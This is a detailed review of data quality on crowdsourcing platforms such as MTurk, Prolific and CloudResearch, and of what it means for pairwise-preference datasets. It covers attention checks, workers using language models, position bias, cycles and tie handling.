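In the summer of 2018, researchers began to report random answers and gibberish from MTurk. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared four waves of participants from before, during and after that summer. During the summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed validity checks, a widely used personality measure became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Dropping the participants who failed the checks reduced these problems.

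The bad answers often came from suspicious locations. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) audited 38 of their own surveys from the previous five years, which had 24,930 respondents. They looked for people who were outside the United States or had hidden their location behind a rented server.

Press reports blamed bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. CloudResearch (formerly TurkPrime) suspected people instead. It identified about sixty server-farm locations and compared the people using them with everyone else, as its researcher Aaron Moss describes in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*. The server-farm group gave worse data on every measure, but nobody in either group failed the tests for bots. The survey also tested knowledge of American English, for example with a picture of an eggplant,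 which people in India call a brinjal. Almost everyone in the server-farm group failed these questions, and nearly everyone else passed.

CloudResearch later held hundreds of video interviews with people who had submitted suspect data for years. Some worked in groups, many spoke little English, and they tended to answer yes to survey questions, even ones about impossible things. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) found forum posts in which Venezuelan workers explained how to get around Amazon's controls, for example by having a relative in the United States open the account.

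CloudResearch sells protection against this kind of fraud, and its test would have counted a convincing bot as a person. But its account fits the other evidence, and *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) cites three studies as having debunked the fear of widespread bots. Prolific, a competing platform, still blames bots. *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era* (Gordon, 2026), by a Prolific researcher, says MTurk became "progressively more polluted with bots" but gives no evidence that the bad responses came from programs.

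Bots and workers from outside the target population affect pairwise data differently. If the requester randomises the sides, a simple bot that clicks at random or always on the same side only pulls the results towards an even split. A careful worker abroad who reads English well gives real preferences, but from the wrong population. Someone who reads English poorly can still compare two photographs, but may judge two chatbot answers by their length or formatting. The habit of saying yes, which caused much of the trouble in surveys, doesn't arise when workers choose the better of two options.

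### Comparisons with Prolific and CloudResearch

Researchers who lost confidence in MTurk had two main alternatives. Prolific recruits and screens its own participants. CloudResearch at first sold filtered access to MTurk's workers and later opened its own platform, Connect. Unfiltered MTurk ranked below Prolific in three comparisons, but these defined good data too differently to give a single figure for the gap.

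Peer and colleagues ran two studies, each with about 500 people per platform. Douglas and colleagues gave an eight-minute survey to people on five platforms, including about 500 on each of the three in the table. O'Connell, Bautista and colleagues, in *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (2025), analysed an April 2022 survey of 354 people from MTurk and 345 from Prolific.

| Study | Measure | MTurk | MTurk through CloudResearch | Prolific |
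|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer and colleagues, 2020, no filters | Passed both attention checks | 46% | 47% | 69% |
| Peer and colleagues, 2021, with filters | Average quality score out of 7 | 4.55 | 5.78 | 5.87 |
| Douglas and colleagues | Met every quality criterion | 26% | 62% | 68% |
| Douglas and colleagues | Cost per good respondent | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 |
| O'Connell and colleagues | Passed every screening step | 10% | – | 44% |
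| O'Connell and colleagues | Cost per good respondent | $33 | – | $6.40 |

Prolific funded the work of Peer and colleagues, and its co-founder was a co-author. When an early version appeared, CloudResearch published a reply by Litman, Moss and colleagues, *Comparing Data Quality on CloudResearch to Prolific*. They objected that Peer and colleagues had switched off CloudResearch's quality filters and so had in effect sampled MTurk twice. They also noted that Prolific participants received £1.50, then worth about $1.92, while the others received $1.50.

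The second study answered both objections by using the filters and making the payments more equal. CloudResearch then scored about as well as Prolific, but MTurk remained well behind, even though its workers needed a 95% approval rate and at least 100 previous submissions. CloudResearch drew on the same workforce, so MTurk evidently still had many careful workers in 2021, but Amazon's ordinary filters did not pick them out.

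Douglas and colleagues took no money from any platform, which makes their comparison more persuasive, but their 26% figure depends on a demanding definition of a good respondent. Respondents could fail at most one of five attention checks, had to take at least three minutes, had to make sense in any comments they left, and could not describe their own data as poor. Their location also had to be one that nobody else in the sample shared, which was true of only 53% of MTurk workers. On the simplest checks, 94% of MTurk workers chose "strongly agree" when told to and 98% correctly multiplied 3 by 4, so passing a short check did not mean that a worker was careful throughout.

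Two other results from the same survey are more relevant to pairwise choices. Participants watched one of three short videos and later picked its description from three options. On MTurk 52% chose correctly, compared with 83% on Prolific. If those who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 28% of MTurk workers and 75% of Prolific participants knew it. The survey also asked the same question about green energy twice, 21 questions apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.54 on MTurk and 0.87 on Prolific. If careful MTurk workers were as consistent as Prolific participants and the rest answered at random, about 62% were careful. If the other 38% also chose at random in a pairwise task, a true win rate of 80% would be measured as about 69%.

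The gap between 28% and 62% shows how much the estimate depends on the question. Remembering a video takes sustained attention, while answering a question about one's own opinion takes a few seconds. Choosing between two slogans is more like answering the opinion question, but choosing between two long chatbot answers is more like remembering the video, because the worker has to read a lot before answering.

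O'Connell and colleagues removed more people, partly for reasons that have little to do with pairwise choices. They paid Amazon an extra 50 cents per person to recruit participants aged 18 to 25, but 125 of the 354 MTurk workers then gave an age outside that range. Excluding those 125, 15% of the workers passed every step. Most of the remaining losses came from two open-ended questions. On Prolific, 153 of the 345 participants (44.35%) passed every step, although the abstract gives 43.34%.

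One screening step was similar to a pairwise task. Participants classified 34 images of people as high or low in weight, and two of the images appeared twice. Among those who had passed the earlier steps, 59% of MTurk workers and 67% of Prolific participants classified both repeated images the same way each time. Only 64 MTurk workers reached this step, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Workers who wrote sensible answers were therefore about as consistent in two-option judgements on either platform. Even on Prolific, a third were inconsistent on at least one image, though some images may have been hard to classify.

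In Peer and colleagues' first study, 41% of the MTurk workers said the site was their main source of income, compared with 8% on Prolific. The worst data came from MTurk workers who said they relied on the site but spent few hours on it each week. Those who spent more hours on it did better, although in the second study this held only for workers who relied on it for their income. If very active workers make most of the choices in a preference dataset, the average choice may therefore be more careful than these surveys of individual workers suggest.

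### Was only one worker in forty genuine?

The bleakest figure for MTurk comes from Webb and Tangney (2022), in *Too Good to Be True*. After screening 529 participants in a study of suicidal thoughts, they concluded that at most 14, or 2.6%, had given valid data. They removed people in this order:

- 193 who were the wrong age or did not have English as their main language
- 136 who twice failed a quiz on the consent form
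- 60 who did not finish
- 16 who failed at least one attention check
- 47 who took less than 20 minutes over a survey meant to take at least 45
- 63 who gave odd or copied answers to open questions.

Cuskley and Sulik reply that the people removed for their age or language, or for failing the quiz, never took part in the study and should not count as invalid participants. They add that people in face-to-face studies also skip consent forms, and that about 25% to 45% fail questions about the forms. The survey was more than twice as long as they consider reasonable online, and they estimate it paid only about $6. It also asked for at least 20 sentences of self-description, which may have bored genuine participants into giving strange answers.

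These objections are convincing for the 2.6% figure. Of the 140 people who finished, 124 passed all three attention checks. Webb and Tangney acknowledge that short surveys with fixed answer choices might produce better data, and they did not offer their figure as an estimate for all of MTurk.

Cuskley and Sulik estimate that about 60% of unfiltered MTurk workers gave acceptable data. They cite Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, which tested 900 workers from an ordinary MTurk sample and from the groups that CloudResearch had approved or blocked. CloudResearch had vetted about 165,000 workers and approved about 100,000, or 61%. Four of the study's six co-authors also signed CloudResearch's reply to Prolific, so this estimate is not independent of the company either.

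Cuskley and Sulik argue that researchers are responsible for ensuring good data, and that MTurk suits short studies without dozens of agree-or-disagree questions. Pairwise tasks avoid those questions, and each choice is quick. But a worker may make hundreds of choices in a row, which can be just as boring as a long questionnaire.

### When opposite statements agree

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, used a simpler test. Participants rated how well each statement in 27 contradictory pairs, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", described them. People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so among careful respondents the two sets of ratings should correlate negatively.

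In 2024, Kay gave the same questionnaire to four American samples: 100 people from Connect, 100 from Prolific, 400 from MTurk without any filters, and 600 MTurk workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Everyone received $1.15, or about $8 an hour. Union College, where Kay had a post, funded the work, and none of the platforms did.

On Connect, 21 of the 27 pairs had a clear negative correlation, and on Prolific, 23 did. In each MTurk sample, 26 had a clear positive correlation. For example, MTurk workers who said they never got sick also tended to say they were almost always suffering from a cold. The only exception was the pair about being a Democrat or a Republican, whose correlation was close to zero.

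Kay then removed people who averaged less than two seconds per question, gave the same answer to more than half the questions in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This excluded 47% of the unfiltered sample and 61% of the supposedly better one. The table gives the correlations for four of the pairs.

| Statements | Connect | Prolific | MTurk, no filters | After screening | MTurk, experienced workers | After screening |
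|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sick / almost always has a cold | −0.25 | −0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Talks a lot / rarely talks | −0.56 | −0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Extrovert / introvert | −0.85 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Democrat / Republican | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.23 |

After screening, 18 of the 27 pairs in the unfiltered sample and 7 in the experienced sample still had a clear positive correlation. The count of 7 overstates the screening's success, because Kay used a strict significance threshold to account for testing many pairs. At the ordinary 5% level, another 8 pairs in the experienced sample had positive correlations, and only 2 had negative ones.

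If the careless workers had answered at random, they would mostly have pulled the correlations towards zero. Kay's explanation for the positive ones is that many workers gave the same answer to question after question, or alternated between two neighbouring answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Suppose that a share *c* of workers give the same answer to both statements in a pair, and that careful workers' answers have a correlation of −*r*. If both groups have the same average and spread, the correlation in the whole sample is

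*c* − (1 − *c*)*r*

The average correlation was about −0.53 on Connect and 0.41 in the unfiltered MTurk sample. With *r* = 0.53, the correlation turns positive once *c* is just over a third, and the MTurk result implies that *c* was about 62%. This estimate is rough because careless workers may also have given higher answers on average, which would raise the correlation further. Kay also calculated each participant's correlation across the 27 pairs. It was positive for 48% of the unfiltered MTurk workers, 43% of the experienced ones, 1% of participants on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

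The reversal would not occur in a well-designed pairwise task. A worker who gives every statement the same rating creates a false correlation between opposite statements, but if the sides are randomized, a worker who always clicks the same side only pulls the win rate toward 50%. If 62% of workers did this, a true win rate of 80% would fall to about 61%, and a requester would need about seven times as many votes to detect the lead.

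Two of Cuskley and Sulik's objections also apply to Kay's study, which paid less than the $12 an hour they recommend and used the long lists of rating questions they advise against. But people on Connect and Prolific answered the same questions for the same pay and mostly contradicted themselves far less, so the questionnaire and the pay cannot explain the gap unless MTurk workers were unusually sensitive to them.

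Kay concludes that the average dataset from MTurk "simply cannot be trusted". That is a fair warning about questionnaires from 2024, but Kay accepts that data from many years earlier may be better. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 workers in three groups, also in 2024. Workers recruited without any filter, and those with an approval rate of at least 95%, missed many attention checks and tended to repeat the same answer. Workers with the Masters qualification almost never missed a check and did not tend to repeat answers. MTurk therefore still had careful workers in 2024, but requesters could not find them by approval rate alone.

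### Workers who answer with language models

ChatGPT gave workers a new way to save effort when it appeared in late 2022. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract and trained a program to recognise summaries by ChatGPT. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. The sample was very small, with 46 summaries by 44 workers, and the 95% intervals are 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and 31% to 61% for the higher one.

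*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same from a larger study on Prolific. In July 2023, 168 people did the task, and about a third were estimated to have used a language model. The study then randomly assigned 720 people to different precautions. Asking people directly not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text, reduced the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. Asking people afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 people with strong evidence against them, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's website, admitted it.

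The newer evidence is more limited. Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model, and 37% of the unfiltered MTurk sample said yes. Another 27% answered "English", apparently thinking the question was about the language they spoke. The yes answers fit the habit of saying yes that CloudResearch found in its interviews, so they are poor evidence that more than a third of the participants were programs. On Prolific, 3% said yes. In July 2026, Gordon wrote for Prolific that some people use language models to answer open-text questions, but that fears about AI agents taking surveys are "currently overblown". The article gives no rate for either, and Prolific has an interest in reassuring its customers.

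Writing a summary takes several minutes, so using a chatbot saves a lot of time. Comparing two slogans takes a few seconds, less than pasting them into a chatbot, so a worker in a hurry would save more time by clicking at random. Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot when the task involves two long answers, a written justification, or a risk of rejection for careless choices. Prolific says its check for language models is 98.7% accurate on free text, but choices made by clicking provide no text to check.

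Choices made by a language model would be harder to deal with than random ones because they would tend to agree with one another. In the Prolific study, the summaries identified as synthetic were more alike than the human ones and kept more of the important keywords. Like any mistake that workers share, a language model's choices could reverse a close result. A chatbot would also pass most attention checks and consistency tests, so workers who use one could receive the highest ratings from reliability models.

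Most older datasets avoid this problem because of their age. Anthropic published its helpfulness and harmlessness data in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

### Where researchers collect choices now

Researchers who once would have used MTurk can now post pairwise tasks on Prolific or Connect, or buy answers from survey panels. CloudResearch had begun moving its customers from filtered MTurk samples to Connect before Amazon closed the marketplace.

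The newer platforms screen workers more than MTurk does. Gordon reports that Prolific selects 13% of the people on its waiting list and that 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about 7% of applicants get in. The newer platforms also set a minimum hourly wage, which Kay reports is $8.00 on Prolific and $6.50 on Connect, while MTurk required one cent per task. Pairwise choices need not be more expensive as a result. At $8 an hour, a 20-second comparison costs 4.4 cents, or 5.8 cents with the 30% fee that Douglas and colleagues report for Prolific. A five-cent comparison on MTurk cost 6 cents with Amazon's fee.

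Many participants misreport who they are to get better-paid work, even on platforms that screen them. At the end of their second study, Peer and colleagues offered participants a well-paid future study for an age group that did not include them. The share who falsely claimed to qualify was 60% on MTurk, 55% on CloudResearch and 48% on Prolific. Preference datasets collected on the newer platforms therefore also need checks on participants' reported age and background.

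The platforms also share some participants. About 32% of MTurk workers in that study said they used Prolific, and 23% of Prolific participants said they used MTurk. The first figure may be too high because many careless workers say yes to everything. Still, with MTurk gone, more of its workers will probably apply to other platforms, whose quality will depend on how well they screen applicants.

Platforms with more attentive participants can have less representative samples. Cohen and colleagues describe a recent comparison in which Prolific and CloudResearch provided better data than Lucid, a survey panel, but less representative samples. MTurk did badly on both measures. A platform's participants can also change quickly. In July 2021, the make-up of Prolific's participants shifted after a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended the site as a way to make money.

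Survey panels also get careless answers. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, only about 22% of participants from Qualtrics and Dynata, two panel suppliers, passed both attention checks, half the rate on MTurk. Moss cites an industry study that excluded about 40% of participants on four commonly used platforms for inattention or fraud. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison that found no difference in quality between Prolific and MTurk. A platform's good results from a few years ago are therefore weak evidence about the workers it supplies today, and requesters still need to test the workers they recruit.

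## Pairwise-choice studies run on MTurk

Requesters can test workers in a pairwise task by looking for contradictions among their choices. The *Car Preference Dataset* (Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues, 2013) allows this test on a question of taste. American MTurk workers chose between cars on the basis of body type, transmission, engine size and whether the car was a hybrid. In one experiment 60 people judged all 45 pairs of ten cars. In another, with twenty cars, each person judged 38 of the 190 possible pairs.

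The questionnaire also repeated some randomly selected pairs with the order reversed. The files show how many of these controls each worker answered consistently, and the creators let later users decide how many mistakes to allow.

Excluding every worker who fails a repeated pair would remove many good workers along with the bad ones. Suppose a worker sees three pairs a second time with the sides swapped. Someone who clicks at random has a one in eight chance of choosing consistently on all three, and someone who always picks the same side fails every one. But a careful person who repeats 85% of their choices passes all three only 61% of the time. The repeated pairs were also chosen at random, so one worker may have failed on two nearly identical cars and another on an easy pair.

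The ten-car experiment allows a better test. Ten cars form 120 groups of three, and in each group a worker's choices either fit a ranking or form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Random clicking produces cycles in a quarter of the groups, or about 30, so a worker with three cycles was clearly comparing the cars, even if they failed a control. In the twenty-car experiment, 38 randomly chosen pairs would contain only eight or nine complete groups of three, too few to judge an individual worker. The files list the preferred car first and do not record where it appeared on the screen, so they do not allow a direct estimate of position bias.

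### Traps for careless workers

Zhu and Carterette (2010), in *An Analysis of Assessor Behavior in Crowdsourced Preference Judgments*, tried to identify careless workers from their behaviour. MTurk workers compared layouts of the same Yahoo search page with images in different places, answering "left", "right" or "no preference". They earned 13 cents for 17 comparisons, or $1.11 to $1.56 an hour at the advertised five to seven minutes. Two of the 17 pairs were traps showing the same page twice. Zhu and Carterette rejected the eight workers who stated a preference between identical pages and kept 25.

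Zhu and Carterette then plotted how long each of the 25 accepted workers took to make each choice. Seventeen started slowly and settled into a steady pace, two had an occasional long pause, and six alternated between fast and slow answers. Workers also rated the images on each page, and two gave the same rating almost every time. Another two alternated between ratings in a regular pattern, which Zhu and Carterette thought was an attempt to make careless answers look random. They estimated the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at less than one in a thousand.

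These patterns are weak evidence about any one worker. Two of the eight rejected workers looked normal in both timing and ratings, while several accepted workers looked odd. A worker can skim one part of a task and take another seriously, so dull image ratings do not prove that the layout choices were careless. A worker who always answers "no preference" also passes the traps.

Abbassi, Aperjis and Huberman (2011), in *Swayed by Friends or by the Crowd?*, asked MTurk workers to choose between two hotels, or two film trailers, given each one's star rating and the number of friends who recommended it or advised against it. One quality check included an option that was worse on both counts, and another repeated an earlier question with the options reversed. Although the researchers had already required a 95% approval rate, they rejected 33% of responses and continued until they had 350 valid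 ones in each of three studies.

The rejection rate differs from the share of careless workers because random responders sometimes pass the checks and careful people sometimes fail them. A random responder passes both checks a quarter of the time, so if careful people never failed, 44% of the responses must have been random. If careful people contradicted themselves on the repeated question 15% of the time, the figure falls to 30%. Random responses would make up 16% of the accepted data in the first case and 11% in the second. Filtering by response time would not have helped much, since the rejected responses took 153 seconds on average and the accepted ones 175.

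In the accepted choices, each extra star counted for about as much as 3.6 recommendations from friends. Choices were more random for trailers than for hotels, which Abbassi and colleagues attributed to the lower cost and risk of choosing a bad trailer. Random-looking answers can therefore come from people who have read the question but do not care much which option they choose.

### Whether the choices match people's tastes

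Consistency does not show that a ranking reflects what someone likes. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked workers which of three rankings best matched their preferences. They recruited 600 people on a crowdsourcing platform they did not name and had each person judge ten famous paintings in three ways: by choosing between all 45 pairs, by giving one to five stars, and by giving any positive whole number. They built one ranking from each set of answers and did not tell workers which was which.

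Of the 448 people with a single favourite, 243 (54%) picked the ranking from their pairwise choices, 107 the one from star ratings and 98 the one from free numbers. People tended to favour the method they had used last, so Checco and Demartini tested all six orders. The pairwise ranking was the most popular in each.

However, the comparison gave pairwise choices an advantage. They produced 45 answers per person while the other methods produced ten, and a five-star scale forces ties among ten paintings. The result therefore supports a full set of comparisons, which also took longer, over a single round of ratings, but it does not show that one choice is more useful than one rating.

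The MTurk experiments by Shah and colleagues help separate carelessness from difficulty in tasks where the right answer is known. Random answers are wrong half the time, so the 6% error rate for comparing circles means that at most 12% of those answers were random. In the spelling task, 40% of the choices were wrong. Most of those errors came from the task's difficulty, unless it attracted a much worse group of workers or bored them into guessing. Shah and colleagues also fitted statistical models to their data and found, as their theory predicted, that choices gave more accurate final estimates than scores did when the noise in the choices was low enough.

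### Choosing who gets scarce treatment

Researchers have also used pairwise choices to learn moral values. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked MTurk workers which of two patients should receive a kidney. To avoid imposing their own criteria, they first asked 100 other workers which traits a policy should consider. Those workers mentioned age most often (80 times), but the instructions had given age as an example, so the workers may partly have been repeating it.

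In the main survey, 289 people earned $1 each for judging all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. They fitted it once with a free score for each patient and once with a fixed penalty for each trait.

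| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Free score | Score from traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drank heavily, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drank, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
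| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drank heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The paper prints the last column in a different order from its rows, apparently by mistake. In the trait model the penalties multiply, so a young patient with both drawbacks should score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038, and that patient has this score only in the order shown above. With the scores matched to the right patients, the two fits agree closely, so three fixed penalties describe the group's choices almost as well as eight separate scores.

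Freedman and colleagues analysed all 8,092 comparisons (289 participants × 28 comparisons each), so they excluded nobody's answers. The most popular patient still won 94% of the time. By the dilution formula, at most 12% of participants can have answered randomly. The survey ran between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, before the decline in MTurk's data quality.

Half the participants saw the lower-numbered patient on top, and the other half saw the higher-numbered patient on top. Reversing the order mattered more than usual because the lowest numbers went to patients with the traits the researchers expected people to favour. If the lower-numbered patient had always been on top, someone who always clicked the top patient would have produced a ranking with no cycles that looked like a sensible moral view. The reversal meant that the choices of such workers largely cancelled out.

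Freedman and colleagues used the scores in a simulated kidney exchange only to choose between plans with the same number of transplants. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made little difference to who received a kidney. Evenly spread random answers would therefore have done little harm, because they shrink the gaps between scores but keep the order. A crowd with different values could have done much more harm. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their workers' weights in a real exchange.

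In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked workers to compare policies for allocating intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. They simulated 25 policies with British data and described each by 14 outcomes, such as life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group. They tested whether a program learns more by adapting its questions to earlier answers than by asking about random pairs.

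The adaptive program represents a person's values as weights on the outcomes. It keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far, with some allowance for mistakes, and can recommend the policy with the best worst-case result across those sets. For the next question, it picks the pair that would lead to the best recommendation even if the person gave the least helpful answer.

In Johnston and colleagues' study, each worker answered a set of ten adaptive questions and a set of ten random ones, in random order, with three arithmetic puzzles between the sets to clear their memory. In a final question, workers compared the policies recommended after each set. The researchers recruited 250 people and analysed responses from 193. They removed repeat attempts, nonsensical answers to the puzzles, one person who took over an hour, and anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on the first comparison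 or averaged under 3 seconds on the rest. They also removed people who stated a preference when the final question showed the same policy twice.

Of the 193 people, 38 were indifferent at the end. The other 155 favored the adaptive recommendation by 94 to 61, which is about 61% of the decided votes. The paper's headline figure of 21% is the margin of 33 people divided by 155. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefit of such methods depends on how much people's answers vary and on the program's assumptions about their values.

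The study is less informative about the values themselves. Johnston and colleagues noted that 128 of the 193 workers gave a unique series of answers to the adaptive questions, and took this as a sign of diverse preferences. Random clicking would also have produced mostly unique series, because ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 of them. Workers took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each comparison of two columns of 14 figures, so many workers probably looked at only a few of the figures. A surprisingly high 49% said they worked in healthcare. The instructions asked workers to imagine being a healthcare professional, and some may have answered in that role.

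### Do people repeat their choices?

Neither medical study on MTurk asked anyone the same question twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, but on Prolific. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, with 60 pairs per session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs, shuffling the patients' sides and the order of their traits. They discarded sessions with a failed attention check and people who gave fewer than half of the answers, which left 19 of 30 people in one study and 52 of 82 in a larger one.

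They defined stability as the share of times a person made their more common choice. In the larger study, people were divided on three of the six pairs. Nearly everyone agreed on the other three, and stability for those was at least 99%.

| Disputed pair | Choices for patient A | Average stability | Average time, usual choice | Average time, opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
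| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

Stability overstates how often two answers match. Someone who clicks at random on 20 occasions will score about 59% by luck, not 50%. For the second pair, the average and spread of stability imply that a person's answers on two occasions matched about 80% of the time.

Carelessness explains very little of this instability. If random responders score 59%, the 99% stability on the easy pairs implies that at most two or three people in every hundred were responding randomly. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice, whereas someone hurrying would have been faster. They changed their answers most on pairs where their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally (the correlation between stability and the difference in value was 0.54).

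Careless workers contradict themselves on easy and hard pairs alike, while undecided workers do so mainly on hard pairs. Checking which pairs a worker answers inconsistently can therefore help a requester distinguish the two groups. The reversed repeats in the car data would have separated them better if some had used deliberately easy pairs.

The second pair is a real example of the divided crowd described earlier. The votes split 53 to 47, but most people each kept choosing the same patient for two weeks.

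Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and had it predict choices for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The gap between these figures is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the comparison between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used only one session per model. A simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 89%, so much of the apparent inconsistency came from having too little data.

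People who return for ten sessions on Prolific are probably more conscientious than the average MTurk worker, so these figures are best read as what careful people can achieve. On MTurk, Abbassi and colleagues posted the same hotel question twice, and 26% of workers chose the first option the first time and 24% the second. This suggests that the group's choices were stable, but it doesn't show that individuals' choices were, because changes of mind in opposite directions can cancel out.

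### Contradictory cycles

Checking for cycles tests something different from repeating questions, since someone can give the same contradictory answers every time. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) measured cycles on CrowdFlower. Workers judged which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. There were twelve searches with twelve pages each, and at least three people judged each of the 66 possible pairs per search. Workers had to answer at least 70% of test questions correctly.

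When workers had to choose one of the two pages, their combined judgments were consistent with a ranking in 96% of the groups of three pages, and in at least 91% for every search. Random judgments would have been consistent in 75% of groups. This measures the consistency of the crowd rather than of individual workers, who rarely judged all three pairs in a group. An earlier study of trained judges, which Hui and Berberich cite, found that 99% of groups judged by a single person were consistent with a ranking.

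When workers could call two pages equivalent, only 75% of the groups fitted a ranking. Part of the drop follows from adding a third answer, since random verdicts with three equally likely answers per pair fit a ranking, ties included, in just 13 of 27 cases (48%). About four fifths of the inconsistent groups had two or more ties. Only 32% of groups with that many ties fitted a ranking, compared with 90% of those with one tie and 98% of those with none.

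Even careful judges can produce those contradictions. If A is slightly more relevant than B, and B slightly more than C, a judge may call both pairs equal and still notice the larger difference between A and C. Requesters can save money by skipping some pairs and inferring the answers from a ranking. This is fairly reliable with forced choices, but when workers can declare ties, a tie between A and B and another between B and C aren't enough to infer that A and C tie.

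### Position bias

People usually favour the first item in a list, but not always when there are only two. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018), MTurk workers picked the best of either two or eight randomly ordered answers to questions from a forum about English. With eight answers, workers favoured those near the top. With two, they favoured the lower one, and Burghardt and colleagues could not say why. They reported a p-value below one in a million for this preference. With 913 such choices, an ordinary test gives a p-value that low only if workers chose the lower answer about 58% of the time or more.

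The bias changed direction when the page showed invented vote counts and put the answer with more votes on top. Workers then chose the upper of two answers 58% of the time. One batch of workers had the Masters qualification and voted much like everyone else, so selecting experienced workers would not have removed the bias.

Other studies found little position bias. On CrowdFlower, the 2,760 forced choices split 51% to 49% between the two sides. Johnston and colleagues found no clear effect of the side on which the adaptive recommendation appeared, although it appeared on the left for 117 people and on the right for 76. A fair random draw would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Even if a fifth of the workers had always clicked left, the imbalance would have added only about 4 points to the 21-point margin.

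The size and even the direction of position bias depend on the page, so a requester cannot correct for it with a standard figure. A requester who both randomises and records the side of each option can measure the bias on that page.

### Undecided workers and the tie option

Forcing a choice makes an undecided worker look like a random responder. A tie option avoids this, but workers use it very unevenly. In Johnston and colleagues' study, participants said they were indifferent on 9% of questions, and 54% of participants never said so. On CrowdFlower, 39% of judgements were ties.

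Hui and Berberich compared crowd workers' judgments with those of trained judges. When the trained judges had rated two pages equally relevant, the workers' forced choices split 47 to 53, while 60% of judgments made with a tie option were ties. When the trained judges had rated one page more relevant, forced choices matched theirs 81% of the time. With a tie option, 62% matched, 31% were ties and 7% favored the other page, so about 90% of the judgments that picked a page matched the trained judges'. Workers also agreed with one another less when they could choose a tie, apparently because they differed on how big a difference should count.

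Hui and Berberich concluded that forced choices were of higher quality than choices with a tie option. That ranking depends on how they scored the pairs that the trained judges had rated equal. A forced choice can never match an equal rating, but they assumed agreement on half of these pairs. Without that assumption, forced choices matched the trained judges on 59% of pairs, and choices with a tie option matched them on 61%.

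Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 8 choose A, 2 choose B and 90 call it a tie. If the researcher drops the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining votes and leads by 1.39 in a Bradley–Terry fit. If each tie counts as half a win for each option, A wins 53% and leads by 0.12. Dropping ties therefore makes an almost even pair look like a strong preference. It is only appropriate when the question is which option people favor among those who have a preference.

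Counting ties as half-wins gives the same average as forcing a choice if undecided people would have split evenly. If they would have leaned towards the lower or longer answer, half-wins are more accurate. Johnston and colleagues' program used ties differently. It treated a choice of A as evidence only that A was worth at least about as much as B, but a tie as evidence that the two were worth nearly the same, which rules out more sets of weights. A careless click on "indifferent" could therefore cause a larger error than a careless choice.

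A tie can also mean several things. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) describes a website where people who could not decide between two ideas could say they liked both, liked neither, thought them the same or did not know enough. Only some of these answers mean that the options are equally good. Someone who does not know enough has given no preference, and counting that answer as half a win for each side would pull the scores together without evidence that the options are similar.

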